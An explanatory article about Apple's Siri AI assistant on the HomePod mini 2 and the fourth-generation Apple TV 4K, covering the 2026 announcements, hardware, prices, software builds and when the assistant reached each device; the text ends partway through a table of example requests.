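# Siri AI on the HomePod mini 2 and the 2026 Apple TV 4K: what was announced, what arrived later, and which devices get it

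## What are these devices, and why were they waiting for a new Siri?

Apple's HomePod mini is a small smart speaker, and its Apple TV 4K is a box that connects to a television and plays streaming video. Both respond to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. On October 13, 2026, Apple announced a new version of each and advertised both with Siri AI, a rebuilt Siri that it had first shown that June on phones, computers and watches. The speaker then on sale was six years old, and the box was four. According to press reports, Apple had finished the new devices in 2025 but held them back until Siri AI worked.

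### The speaker and the box

The original HomePod mini came out in 2020 at $99. It is 3.3 inches tall and has no screen. Apple (2020) sold it mainly as a music player. It streams Apple Music, podcasts and radio, several of them can play in sync in different rooms, and two in one room work as a stereo pair. It is also a home hub that passes commands to compatible lights, locks and thermostats, even while the owner is out. A touch surface on top handles play, pause and volume. For most other things, the owner has to talk to it or use an iPhone.

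Siri on the speaker handled a set of commands. People could ask it to play a song, turn off the lights, start a sleep timer, or send a spoken message to a HomePod in another room. They could also ask "What's my update?" to hear the news, weather, traffic and the day's appointments. Siri could tell members of a household apart by voice. Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests* describes a setting that let it send and read a person's messages, check their calendar and make their calls. Siri's abilities on the speaker were limited, so Apple's 2020 feature list includes sending web search results to the user's iPhone to be viewed there.

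The Apple TV 4K runs on tvOS. It runs apps such as Netflix, plays music and games, and works as a home hub too. Users usually reach Siri by holding down a button on the remote and speaking. Siri arrived on Apple's TV boxes in 2015, two years before the first 4K model. Apple (2015) said users could search iTunes, Netflix, Hulu, HBO and Showtime at once by title, genre, cast, crew, rating or popularity, with requests such as "Find movies with Jason Bateman." With the first 4K box, Apple (2017) added "Show me movies in 4K" and promised live sports by voice later that year.

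By 2021 the list had barely changed. Apple (2021) mentioned searching for specific shows, controlling the smart home, and checking scores or the weather. The following year, Apple (2022) announced a redesigned Siri that recognised who was speaking and answered "What should I watch?" with recommendations for that person. This was about as close as the old assistant came to discussing what to watch. Its other features were mostly lookups, which worked for viewers who already knew the title, actor or decade but didn't help much with a half-remembered plot.

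Even simple commands could fail. In May 2024, a bug stopped Siri on the HomePod from giving the time unless the user named a place. MacRumors (2024) reported the bug and added that smart home owners had been complaining for months. When they asked Siri to turn off the living room lights, lights in another room would change instead. The time bug was small and easy for Apple to fix, but the lighting problem was more significant because controlling the home is one of the main reasons to own the speaker.

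It matters which generation of these devices a person owns, because Apple restricts its newer AI features to newer chips.

| Device | Announced | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Original HomePod mini | October 2020 | S5 |
| HomePod mini 2 | October 2026 | S10 |
| Apple TV 4K, first generation | September 2017 | A10X Fusion |
| Apple TV 4K, second generation | April 2021 | A12 Bionic |
| Apple TV 4K, third generation | October 2022 | A15 Bionic |
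| Apple TV 4K, fourth generation | October 2026 | A19 |

The S chips come from the Apple Watch and the A chips from iPhones and iPads, so the two devices differ greatly in computing power. The S5 first appeared in a 2019 watch, as 9to5Mac's *New HomePod mini 2* pointed out before the launch, and even the S9 then rumoured for the new speaker is too weak to run the AI models that a recent iPhone runs by itself. *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI auf alten HomePods* (Schwuchow, 2026) is the source for the S10 in the table. Apple last updated the full-size HomePod in January 2023 and left it unchanged in October 2026.

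### Siri AI, Siri Classic and Apple Intelligence

Apple introduced Siri AI on June 8, 2026 at WWDC, its annual developer conference. It opened with something close to an apology: "There are times when you expect more from Siri," according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Siri AI' at WWDC 2026* (2026).

Apple (2026) presented Siri AI as an entirely new version of Siri, and the biggest difference is that users can hold a conversation with it. They can follow almost any answer with another question, and a separate Siri app saves past conversations and syncs them across devices. Siri AI also has what Apple calls world knowledge, which means it can search the web and compose an answer, for instance about where to see the next solar eclipse or when a musician is coming to town. On the old speaker, Apple's web search feature sent the results to a phone.

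Siri AI can also use personal context, which is the information in a user's own messages, mail, photos and apps. The old Siri could read out a new message on request, but Siri AI can find a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email, without the user saying where to look. It can answer questions about what is on the screen and do more inside apps, such as drafting an email or editing a batch of photos and sharing them. Apple also gave it writing tools and a mode in the iPhone's camera, neither of which has an obvious use on a speaker.

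Siri AI is a beta, meaning that Apple offers it for use but does not yet consider it finished, and users have to turn it on. Anyone who doesn't or can't turn it on keeps the earlier assistant. In the first test version of iOS 27, the 2026 iPhone software, Siri looked and behaved just as it had the year before until the user opted in and got through a waiting list. iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up* calls this earlier assistant Siri Classic.

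Apple's support site makes finer distinctions, between Siri AI, "Siri with Apple Intelligence" and plain Siri. A device's settings show the name "Siri Classic" only if the owner can choose between versions. An original HomePod mini doesn't offer that choice, so its owner will never see the label. Still, it is a convenient name for the older assistant on any device that has it.

Apple Intelligence is a broader and older term than Siri AI. Apple introduced it in June 2024 as a set of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, such as rewriting text, summarising notifications and making pictures (Apple, 2024). The name also covers the models behind these features. According to Apple (2026), it built the 2026 generation of these models with Google and its Gemini models. They run partly on the device and partly on servers. Siri AI uses Apple Intelligence, as do many features unrelated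 to Siri, such as extending the edges of a photo or sorting browser tabs by topic. A device can therefore have Apple Intelligence switched on and still run Siri Classic.

Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), an overview of the day's announcements, lists Siri AI for iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and the Apple Vision Pro headset, but not for Apple TV or HomePod. People can also speak to Siri AI through AirPods and, in the car, through CarPlay. The same document announces tvOS 27 and pictures an Apple TV, but it doesn't include tvOS among the systems that get Siri AI. Cult of Mac observed that Apple never mentioned the HomePod when it talked about Apple Intelligence.

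Apple gave no reason for leaving them out. In August, eWeek's *Apple TV 4K Rumors Point to A17 Pro* (2026) raised one difficulty, which is that a television belongs to a whole household. An assistant that reads its owner's email on a phone needs some way to know whose email it may read aloud in a living room. Most of the Apple press assumed another explanation, that Apple had not yet announced the devices that would get Siri AI.

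### Two years of delays

In June 2024, Apple announced the features that eventually arrived as Siri AI. It said Siri would be able to act on a request like "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended", whether Jamie had recommended it in a text or an email. If the user asked "When is Mom's flight landing?", Siri would find the flight in the user's messages and check it against live tracking. Apple meant to deliver these features during the life of iOS 18, the iPhone software of 2024 and 2025.

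In March 2025 Apple confirmed that its more personalized Siri was delayed. "It's going to take us longer than we thought to deliver on these features", spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy said in a statement to the Apple commentary site Daring Fireball, adding that Apple expected to release them "in the coming year". *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) prints the statement in full. Roy gave no cause for the delay and did not mention a speaker or a TV box.

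Evidence for the cause comes from a leak. That same month, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, whose reporting is the source for most of what follows, published details of an internal Apple meeting. *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) highlights a passage in which an executive named Walker told staff that the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Daring Fireball had already pointed out that a wrong answer about Mom's flight could mean somebody drives to the airport three hours late. MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27* (2026) later attributed the problem to an inadequate underlying architecture, which would fit with Apple's claim in 2026 to have rebuilt Siri from the ground up.

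Daring Fireball took "the coming year" to mean the next annual round of software and told readers they could count on it, which proved optimistic. The next reported target was iOS 26.4, in spring 2026. O'Boyle, relaying Gurman in *There's a good reason we've not had a new Apple TV 4K*, writes that Siri missed that too because it still wasn't working properly. Apple released iOS 27 and its companion systems on September 14, 2026, according to its own list of announcements. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* reports that the new assistant included what Apple had promised in 2024, and more.

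### The finished hardware

Gurman had been reporting on a new Apple TV and a new HomePod mini since 2024. The press expected both in the autumn of 2025, but neither arrived. Over the following year he repeatedly gave much the same explanation for the delay, adding slightly more detail each time.

The first device Bloomberg tied to the Siri delay in 2026 was a third product, a smart home display that Apple would later sell as HomeView. Bloomberg Law carried the opening of the story in March as *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026). Apple had planned the display for spring 2025, moved it to March 2026 in the hope that Siri would be ready, and then moved it again, according to people with knowledge of the matter who asked not to be named.

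Two weeks later, Gurman wrote that Apple was also holding the new HomePod mini and Apple TV for the new Siri, and that both had been "ready" since the year before (MacRumors, *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini Remain 'Ready' to Launch*, 2026). Apple's shops were running low on the old models. At the end of May, he wrote that the hardware had been "done for months" and that employees at Apple's Cupertino headquarters were already using it (MacRumors, *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini Are 'Nearly Ready' to Launch*, 2026). In a later newsletter, which 9to5Mac quoted, he wrote that Apple had designed the devices to launch "in tandem" with the new Siri.

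By late July, readers were tired of hearing that the devices were "nearly ready to launch". A commenter on MacRumors' *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini Reportedly 'Nearly Ready to Launch'* reasonably asked why Apple couldn't have released the new Apple TV with the existing tvOS the previous winter and added Siri later. Meanwhile, that summer Apple raised the starting price of the 2022 Apple TV 4K from $129 to $199 and of the original HomePod mini from $99 to $129. 9to5Mac's *New Apple TV 4K* noted that Apple blamed the cost of memory and storage.

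MacRumors, 9to5Mac and O'Boyle were all repeating Gurman, a well-connected reporter whose sources are anonymous, so their reports don't independently confirm his. In his favour, he correctly said in July that both devices would arrive in the autumn with faster chips that support Siri AI.

Apple's own software contains some independent evidence. Macworld found references to Siri AI in the HomePod setup process in a test version of tvOS 27, according to 9to5Mac's *tvOS 27 beta code references Siri AI for HomePod, Apple TV*. eWeek reported that the sixth test version, released in August, contained a disabled component that tvOS 26 lacked, with an identifier linked to the new Siri. These findings show that Apple was preparing Siri AI for the HomePod and Apple TV while its public list still omitted them. They can't show that the new devices were already finished and waiting.

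In August 2025, Apple software pointed to an A17 Pro for the next Apple TV, which made sense because that is the oldest iPhone chip able to run Apple Intelligence. The Apple TV released in November 2026 instead has the A19, which is two generations newer. Rumours about the HomePod mini 2's chip were more accurate. They predicted an S9 or later, and it has an S10. MacRumors' *What's Happening With the HomePod Mini 2* had explained in April that the S9, S10 and S11 are practically the same chip.

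On October 13, a month after Siri AI came out on iPhones, Apple promised it for the HomePod mini 2 only "in a future software update". Hackett (2026) pointed out that wording with some surprise in *Siri AI Coming to HomePod mini 2 ‘In a Future Software Update’*. If Gurman's sources were right, Apple had held back a finished speaker for most of a year to launch it with the new assistant, but then released it without the assistant.

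## What did Apple announce on October 13, 2026?

On October 13, Apple announced the HomePod mini 2 and the fourth-generation Apple TV 4K in separate press releases and began taking orders for both. The HomePod costs $149 and reached stores on October 30, as Hardy reported in *HomePod mini 2 arrives in stores with improved audio* (2026). The Apple TV costs $299 and went on sale on November 13. Each looks almost the same as the product it replaces. The changes are mostly in the chips, the microphones and how the two devices work together.

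The same day, Apple introduced two versions of HomeView, a $299 home hub with a 7-inch square display (Miller, 2026, *Apple unveils new HomeView smart display*). It also launched the Apple Home Collection, a range of cameras, thermostats, temperature sensors and a door lock that it developed with LG Electronics and Schneider Electric (MacRumors, 2026, *Apple Launches 'Apple Home Collection' With Cameras, Lock, Thermostats and More*).

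### The HomePod mini 2

The new speaker comes in pink, green, blue, white and midnight, according to the copy of Apple's release in MacDailyNews' *Apple reveals HomePod mini 2 with support for Siri AI* (2026). Pink and green are new, and the original's orange and yellow are gone. The speaker is the same height as the original and has the same 3.9-inch width. Apple's *HomePod mini 2 Technical Specifications* lists its weight as 335 grams, which is 10 grams (about 0.02 pounds) less than the 345 grams listed in *HomePod mini*, Apple's equivalent page for the original. MacRumors' buying guide, *HomePod mini 2*, gives the difference as 0.2 pounds, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

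The parts that produce the sound haven't changed much either. Both generations have one full-range driver (the powered part of the speaker) and two passive radiators (unpowered surfaces that move with the air inside and strengthen the bass). The new model has three microphones, down from four.

The chip is a bigger change. The S10, which Apple first used in the Apple Watch Series 10, replaces the S5. It analyses music as it plays and adjusts the overall loudness, the gap between quiet and loud passages, and the movement of the driver and radiators. Apple lists this kind of real-time tuning for the original as well, so the S10 does the same job with more computing power. Reviewers will have to judge whether the difference is audible.

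The HomePod mini 2 also has Wi-Fi 6E, Bluetooth 6 and Thread, a low-power wireless network for smart home accessories. Its Ultra Wideband chip uses short-range radio to detect when an iPhone comes near, so the owner can pass a song from the phone to the speaker.

Apple gave more attention to a feature called Sound Glow, which makes the top of the speaker light up and pulse with the music's bass and treble. The colours come from the album artwork, and background sounds such as rain have their own animations. The feature is decorative, and McNeal (2026), in *Apple's HomePod mini 2 is here to challenge Google Home Speaker*, called it a light show.

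The other addition lets Mac owners set a HomePod mini 2 as the computer's default speaker for films, games and video calls, or use two for stereo. According to MacRumors, this needs a Mac with Wi-Fi 6E or later. An older Mac can still send sound to the speaker through AirPlay, Apple's system for streaming audio and video between devices.

Siri AI appears in the headline of the release, though it was still to come.

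### The fourth-generation Apple TV 4K

The new Apple TV 4K with 128GB of storage costs $299, or $49.83 a month for six months (MacDailyNews, *Apple unveils $299 next-gen Apple TV 4K*, 2026). People in the US and 29 other countries could order it on the first day (Voorhees, *The Apple TV 4K Gets Siri AI, an A19 Chip*, 2026). Levytam confirmed that it went on sale on November 13 as planned (*New Apple TV 4K With A19 and Siri AI Now Available*, 2026).

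The 2026 Apple TV 4K has an A19 chip, which Apple first used in the iPhone 17. Apple (2026) claims that the CPU, the general-purpose part of the chip, is up to 50% faster than in the previous model, and that the GPU, which draws the graphics, is up to twice as fast. The previous model, from 2022, has an A15 Bionic, a chip that dates from 2021. Christoffel (2026), in *New Apple TV 4K vs previous model*, calls the improvement an especially sizable leap. It is a large jump for a single product update, but a 50% gain over four generations of chip averages only about 11% per generation. Apple's figures are also maximums. The company says the faster chip makes navigation quicker and animations smoother, though games will probably benefit most.

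The A19 also has a dedicated circuit for decoding AV1, a video compression format that needs less data than older formats for the same picture quality, so the rest of the chip doesn't have to decode the video. When a streaming service sends video in AV1, viewers get the same picture over a slower connection or a better picture over the same connection.

Apple's specifications for the 2026 Apple TV 4K list Wi-Fi 7, Bluetooth 6, Thread and Gigabit Ethernet. Wi-Fi 7 makes a difference only with a Wi-Fi 7 router. As a home hub, the Apple TV can use Apple Intelligence to describe security camera recordings and summarise notifications in the Home app.

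The most noticeable change in daily use is probably the microphones. Earlier boxes relied on the one in the remote, but the new box has three far-field microphones of its own, which can pick up speech from across a room. A viewer can say "Siri" or "Hey Siri" from the sofa to start a show or dim the lights without the remote. The remote still has its Siri button.

Microphones next to a television pick up the film as well as the person speaking, and the film is often louder. Apple addresses this with echo cancellation. Systems of this kind use the box's own copy of the soundtrack it is playing. Software estimates how that soundtrack will sound after it has crossed the room and bounced off the walls, then subtracts the estimate from what the microphones have picked up. Most of what remains is the voice.

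Having several microphones also helps. A voice reaches each one at a slightly different moment, and software can use those differences to favour sound from the direction of the person talking. Apple claims only that the box can isolate a user's voice from background sound and recognise the wake word while audio is playing. If the method works in the usual way, the box should pick out a voice more easily over its own soundtrack than over a games console on the same television, because it has no copy of the console's sound to subtract.

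The remote looks the same as before but now works with Find My, Apple's app for locating lost devices. Owners can make the remote play a sound or use Precision Finding, in which an iPhone shows the distance and direction to it. In Apple's picture of the feature, an iPhone 18 Pro shows that the remote is 80 feet ahead.

### Four-speaker surround sound

The HomePod mini 2 and the new Apple TV 4K can be combined in a new surround sound system with four speakers, two of which can go at the back of the room. Previously, according to Apple's *Set up home cinema audio with HomePod or HomePod mini*, an Apple TV 4K could play its sound through only one HomePod or two as a stereo pair. Two speakers beside a television can't physically put a sound behind the viewer.

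The owner needs a fourth-generation Apple TV 4K and four speakers, which can be four HomePod mini 2s, four second-generation HomePods (the full-size model from 2023), or two of each. In a mixed set, the two front speakers must be the same model, and so must the two rear speakers. Apple's picture shows the larger HomePods at the front and the minis at the back, which makes sense because most of a film's dialogue and music comes from the front.

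At list prices, an Apple TV 4K and four HomePod mini 2 speakers cost $895 together. Replacing two of the minis with full-size HomePods, which are $349 each, raises the total to $1,295, and replacing all four raises it to $1,695.

Once the speakers are in place, the four speakers and the box automatically work out where each speaker is in the room and set its timing and level. Both adjustments matter because few people sit at an equal distance from all four speakers. If the front pair is three metres from the sofa and the rear pair is one metre away, the rear speakers' sound arrives almost 6 milliseconds early, because sound travels about 343 metres per second. It also arrives louder, by about 9.5 decibels in open air and by less in a furnished room because of reflections. A calibrated system delays the nearer speakers and turns them down so that all four sound balanced from the sofa.

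Apple's release describes the result of the calibration but not the method. Some further detail comes from a MacRumors report, relayed by TechRadar before the launch, on code in a beta of audioOS 27, Apple's internal name for HomePod Software. The code named four positions (front left, front right, rear left and rear right) and referred to room calibration, mapping of the speakers' positions and timing adjustments, all of which match the announcement. It also referred to bass management and dialogue enhancement, which would make sense in a system with neither a subwoofer for the lowest notes nor the centre speaker that usually carries speech in a home cinema. But code in a beta is only evidence of what Apple was working on.

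Apple's specifications for the HomePod mini 2 list "Surround sound with Apple TV 4K" but don't mention Dolby Atmos, a surround format that adds height to the sound. The original HomePod mini doesn't support Dolby Atmos surround, according to Apple's support page.

Apple also offers a second mode for four speakers, Whole Room Audio, which it recommends for parties and watching sport. According to MacRumors, speakers in diagonally opposite corners play the same stereo channel. For example, the front-left and rear-right speakers might play the left channel while the other two play the right. Each side of the room then has one speaker for each channel, so the sound has no front or back, as surround sound does, and guests hear roughly the same stereo sound wherever they stand.

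### New hardware and new software

Some of these features need hardware that older devices don't have. A software update can't give the 2022 Apple TV 4K microphones, an AV1 decoder or Wi-Fi 7. It also can't add Precision Finding, which Apple announced for the new remote, to older remotes.

Apple names only the fourth-generation Apple TV 4K as supporting four-speaker surround sound, and its list of compatible speakers doesn't include the original HomePod mini from 2020. Someone who owns two original minis therefore can't buy two new ones and use the old pair as rear speakers, though the old pair can still work in stereo. Owners of the second-generation HomePod can use their existing speakers for surround sound once they have the new Apple TV 4K.

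MacRumors lists Sound Glow for the original HomePod mini as well as the HomePod mini 2. The original already had coloured lights under its touch surface, so Apple could add the effect with software. On the day of the announcement, McNeal presented Sound Glow as the visible difference between the two generations, and Apple's release for the new speaker gives the same impression.

Siri AI doesn't always require new hardware. Voorhees pointed out on the first day that the second- and third-generation Apple TV 4K would get it too. The new model's microphones change how viewers call up the assistant, but viewers with an older model can use the button on the remote.

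### How the prices changed

Apple raised the price of both products twice in 2026, first on the old models in June and then with the new ones in October.

| Product | Launch price of the previous model | From June 2026 | New model, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomePod mini | $99 (2020) | $129 | $149 |
| Apple TV 4K, cheapest version | $129 with 64GB (2022) | $199 with 64GB | $299 with 128GB |

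The HomePod mini's price has risen by half since 2020, and most of that increase came in June, before the new model went on sale. The Apple TV 4K's price rose more steeply in June, by 54% according to Yanko Design's *Apple TV 4K Is Coming September 9, With a Gemini-Powered Siri*. The new Apple TV 4K costs $100 more than the June price.

The new Apple TV 4K costs $299, about twice as much as the closest model from 2022. That model cost $149, according to MacRumors' *New Apple TV Now Available at Apple Stores With These 10 Changes* (2022), and also had 128GB of storage, Ethernet and Thread. The $129 model from 2022 is a less fair comparison because Apple (2022) sold it with Wi-Fi only and kept Ethernet and Thread for the 128GB version.

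The 2022 prices were also unusually low by Apple's standards. The 2021 model had started at $179 with 32GB, and in 2022 Apple cut the entry price by $50 and doubled the storage. In 2026 it doubled the storage again but no longer offers a cheaper version with less storage. The extra space is for apps and games, so households that only stream films pay for storage they may never fill.

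## When did Siri AI reach each device?

The fourth-generation Apple TV 4K very probably had Siri AI when it went on sale on November 13, 2026. Apple brought Siri AI to the 2021 and 2022 Apple TV 4K models the same day. The HomePod mini 2 went on sale without it on October 30, and five weeks later only owners who had installed test software could use it on the speaker.

The dates are easy to confuse because "beta" refers to two things. Siri AI is itself a beta, even on devices running finished software. Apple also releases beta versions of whole operating systems, first to registered developers and then to members of the public who sign up as testers. The Apple TV 4K has Siri AI in finished software, but as of December 4, the HomePod mini 2 had it in beta software, which most owners never install.

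The table gives the date on which owners could first get Siri AI in finished software.

| Device | On sale | Software at sale | Siri AI in finished software | Status of Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomePod mini 2 | October 30, 2026 | HomePod Software 27.2 | Not by December 4, 2026 | Beta, available since November 30 in test software only |
| Apple TV 4K, fourth generation | November 13, 2026 | tvOS 27.2, in a separate build | November 13, 2026 | Beta, off until the owner turns it on |
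| Apple TV 4K, third generation | 2022 | tvOS 16 | November 13, 2026, with tvOS 27.2.1 | Beta, off until the owner turns it on |
| Apple TV 4K, second generation | 2021 | tvOS 14 | November 13, 2026, with tvOS 27.2.1 | Beta, off until the owner turns it on |

### The promise for the HomePod mini 2

Apple disclosed on October 13 that the HomePod mini 2 would go on sale without Siri AI, its main new feature, but only in the fine print. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple confirms HomePod mini 2 won’t have Siri AI at launch*, found the notice that morning in both the press release and Apple's website. Apple promised the feature in a "future software update" but gave no version number or month. Orders opened the same day, so a careful buyer could learn of the delay before paying.

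Some of Apple's national websites don't mention the promise in their main text. Apple's Irish page for the HomePod mini 2, which also advertised a Black Friday gift card, refers only to "Siri". Its sample requests are to play pop hits in the bedroom, text a friend and give the travel time to the airport, the kind of commands the old assistant was built for. Apple's Malaysian page is nearly identical. On both pages, the words "Siri AI" appear only in the written description of a photograph, which mentions a "Siri AI glow" on top of the speaker.

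Limited availability may explain the difference. Schwarzenbach (2026) writes in *iOS 27.3 und Co* that Siri AI on the speaker works at first only in English and only in selected countries, including the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The list is incomplete, so it's unclear whether Ireland or Malaysia is included.

HomePod Software 27.2 came out a few days before the HomePod mini 2 reached shops. Version 27.2.1 followed on November 13, alongside the update that put Siri AI on older Apple TVs. *audioOS 27.2.1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes MacRumors' Joe Rossignol, who reported that the update did not enable Siri AI on the HomePod mini 2. A month after the announcement and two weeks after the first sales, Apple's website still listed the feature as "coming in a future software update".

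### Two builds of tvOS 27.2

The new Apple TV 4K is a harder case because two pieces of software are both called tvOS 27.2. Every Apple release has a version number, which owners see, and a build number, which identifies the exact software. Apple can issue one version in several builds for different devices, sometimes with different features.

Apple released the first version of tvOS 27.2 on October 26. Its main addition was four-speaker surround sound, which requires a box that wasn't available to buy until 18 days later. The release did not bring Siri AI to older boxes, and no setting could turn it on.

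On November 2, Apple released another build of tvOS 27.2, numbered 24K154, only for the fourth-generation Apple TV 4K. Tsai (2026), in *tvOS 27.2*, quotes a 9to5Mac report that cites an X post by a user called pdfu. Pdfu found that the new build enabled Siri AI on the new Apple TV and that Apple had previously restricted the feature to internal builds. Chawake (2026), in *Apple ships new tvOS 27.2 build for upcoming Apple TV 4K*, wrote more cautiously that the build was "potentially enabling" Siri AI.

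The timing fits a launch-day update, since Apple was already taking orders and the sale was 11 days away. Boxes that left the factory before November 2 would have needed to download the new build when first connected, so some buyers may have had to update before they could try Siri AI.

A single post on X is weak evidence for a launch feature, but pdfu has a good record on this subject. Rossignol's report that HomePod Software 27.2.1 lacked Siri AI links to a post by pdfu, and the report matched Apple's website at the time. 9to5Mac later verified another of pdfu's findings, about a test version of tvOS 27.3.

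Other coverage also suggests that the new Apple TV had Siri AI at launch. TecStudio's *tvOS 27.3 beta 2 leva Siri com IA a testadores* (2026), citing 9to5Mac, reports that the fourth-generation box supports Siri AI from the factory. "Supports" is slightly ambiguous, because a device can support a feature that its maker hasn't yet turned on. Levytam's article on the first day of sales mentions Siri AI in its headline, but this is weaker evidence, since Apple had been advertising the box with Siri AI for a month and the headline may only repeat that.

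*Update your Apple TV 4K now to add Siri AI* (Hardy, 2026) provides an indirect check, because it describes tvOS 27.2.1 as bringing Siri AI to models "dating back years". If the new box had also been waiting for that update, that would have been the bigger news, since Apple had started selling it that day. Hardy's article appeared about six hours after Levytam's report that the box was on sale. Publication times are only a rough guide to release times, but they suggest that the first buyers relied on build 24K154 rather than tvOS 27.2.1.

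Together, this evidence supports a gap of zero days for the fourth-generation Apple TV 4K. However, the German site SmartHome Kompass (2026), in an article written with AI tools, describes Siri AI on the Apple TV 4K as a beta that the owner turns on under Settings, General and Siri. Until then, the device runs Siri Classic, so a buyer who never opened that menu could easily have concluded that Siri AI was missing.

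### The older Apple TVs

The second- and third-generation Apple TV 4K models got Siri AI with tvOS 27.2.1, 31 days after Apple's announcement. *Apple Releases tvOS 27.2.1 With Siri AI Alongside HomePod 27.2.1* (Levytam, 2026) reports that these older models gained the assistant but the HomePod mini 2 did not yet have it. Owners of these Apple TV models also need a companion device nearby with Siri AI turned on.

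This was a finished update that any owner of those two models could install. It was also the last step in an untidy sequence, in which the build number mattered as much as the version number:

- tvOS 27.2, released on October 26, did not bring Siri AI to the older boxes.
- tvOS 27.2, build 24K154, released on November 2 for the fourth-generation box, reportedly did include it.
- tvOS 27.2.1, released on November 13, brought it to the second and third generations.

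People testing tvOS 27.3 got the option to use Siri AI only in the second beta, on November 16, three days after owners of the older boxes could get it in finished software. A higher version number therefore did not guarantee access to the assistant. Companies often work on several versions at once and have to add a feature finished in one version to the next separately.

The second beta of tvOS 27.3 also shows a screen during setup that introduces Siri AI and asks whether the owner wants to try it or stay with Siri Classic, according to TecStudio. pdfu spotted this screen, and 9to5Mac confirmed it. More people will probably end up with Siri AI when tvOS 27.3 is finished, because a question at setup is harder to miss than an option three menus deep.

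Apple is also promoting Siri AI on the iPhone. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) reports that in the third beta of iOS 27.3, Siri Classic suggests switching to Siri AI when it fails to understand a request.

### HomePod Software 27.3 is still a test version

Siri AI first worked on the HomePod mini 2 outside Apple on November 30, when Apple gave developers the third betas of its 27.3 systems. It needed both HomePod Software 27.3 beta 3 on the speaker and iOS 27.3 beta 3 on the phone (Schwarzenbach, 2026, *Siri AI startet auf HomePod mini 2*). Public testers got the same versions on December 1.

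Owners outside the testing programme won't be offered HomePod Software 27.3, and the latest finished version of iOS isn't the one the speaker needs. Some headlines nevertheless made the update sound like an ordinary release. Sellers (2026), in *Apple posts new HomePod mini 2 firmware with Siri AI support*, told owners that their speakers should update automatically and, if they didn't, to make sure the iPhone had the latest version of iOS and then look in the Home app. Those steps are right for a finished update but won't work for this one.

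*Apple’s HomePod mini 2 now has Siri AI* (Morgan, 2026) is a similar headline, though the summary beneath it mentions the iOS 27.3 beta. *HomePod mini 2 Gains Siri AI in Latest Developer Betas* (Levytam, 2026) has the correct status in its title but describes the release as fulfilling the promise Apple made at launch. That seems premature, because Apple made the promise to everyone who bought the speaker, and very few of them run test software.

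There is strong evidence that 27.3 was a test version. AppleInsider's *HomePod mini 2 gets Siri AI, iPhone Duo face unlocks explained* (2026) reported on release day that the update lets developers talk to Siri AI on the speaker. Pandey's *HomePod mini 2's biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta* (2026) describes it as a chance to try the assistant before an expected December rollout. On December 4, Gizchina was still advising readers who weren't already testing to wait a week or two for the finished version.

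The matching iPhone software also has a build number typical of a test build, 24C5058a, according to MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026). Apple's test builds usually have a four-digit number beginning with 5 and a letter at the end. Its finished builds are usually shorter, like the 24K154 that it released for the new Apple TV.

HomePod mini 2 owners who didn't want to wait could join the public beta programme, but they had to install beta software on an iPhone or iPad as well as on the speaker. The speaker may be harder to restore than the phone or tablet, since SmartHome Kompass warns that a HomePod can be reset only to a limited extent after a beta update.

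Gizchina reported that in the second beta of iOS 27.3, Siri AI could, if asked the right question, reveal content that an app was supposed to keep behind Face ID or a passcode. Apple marked the bug as fixed in the third beta, which also enabled Siri AI on the speaker. The phone poses more of the privacy risk, though a bug like this would be worse on a speaker because it reads its answers aloud to the whole room.

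### How long the wait was, and why

Developers could use Siri AI on the HomePod mini 2 starting 31 days after the speaker went on sale, and public testers could use it after 32 days. As of December 4, 35 days after the speaker went on sale, Apple had not released Siri AI on it to everyone else or given an exact date.

Apple has said only that iOS 27.3 will come out in December. Gizchina guesses December 11 to 14, because the equivalent updates came out on December 11 in 2023 and 2024 and on December 12 in 2025. But it also expects the release candidate, a near-final version for last checks, in the week of December 7, and Apple normally releases the finished version about a week later. That would put the release around December 14 to 18, slightly later than Gizchina's guess. If the speaker's software also comes out in that period, its first buyers will have waited 45 to 49 days.

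Apple published no reason for the delay, and the reporters who covered the story from October to December relayed no explanation from the company.

One possible cause is the speaker's limited memory. Rossignol puts it at 2GB, well below the 8GB a device needs to run Siri AI by itself, so the HomePod mini 2 has to pass requests involving personal context to a companion device. Both devices need new software for this, which would explain why the feature arrived in matching betas for the speaker and the phone.

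The need for a companion device doesn't fully explain the HomePod's wait. The second- and third-generation Apple TVs rely on one too, and their owners had Siri AI in finished software on November 13, 17 days before developers could test it on the speaker. By then Apple had evidently worked out how to pair Siri AI on an iPhone with a device in the living room, so the remaining problem was probably specific to the HomePod. It could have been the speaker's small memory or its lack of a screen for showing answers, but both are guesses.

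Apple seems to have managed the joint launch that Gurman described with the Apple TV 4K, apparently using a build finished less than two weeks before the device went on sale. It could have held the HomePod mini 2 for a few more weeks too, but it would have missed Black Friday and much of the Christmas shopping season.

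## What does Siri AI add to finding films, shows and music?

On the Apple TV 4K, Siri AI lets people describe what they want to watch, ask about a programme while it plays, and start a show that a friend recommended in a message. Apple promises similar help with music on the HomePod mini 2. As described, these features go well beyond Siri Classic, but one of the first reviewers to try Siri AI on a television found it too inconsistent to be useful, and another ranked Siri well behind the assistants from Google and Amazon.

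### Four kinds of request on the television

Siri AI adds conversational searches, follow-up questions and personal context, according to *Older Apple TV 4K Models to Gain Apple Intelligence* (Charlton, 2026). Apple gave examples of each in its October press release.

| Apple's example | What Siri AI shows | Nearest feature in Siri Classic |
|---|---|---|
| "What Apple TV shows won at the Emmy Awards this year?" | Full-screen results with poster art | Search by title, genre, cast, crew, rating or popularity |
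| "More award-winning comedies" | A suggestion that appears with the results | "What should I watch?" |
| "Where was *Pluribus* filmed?" and "Is this appropriate for a 15-year-old?" | A small overlay on the programme | Short factual answers, and "What did she just say?" |
| "Play the show Alinda recommended" | The show itself, if the request works | Recommendations from the viewer's own history |

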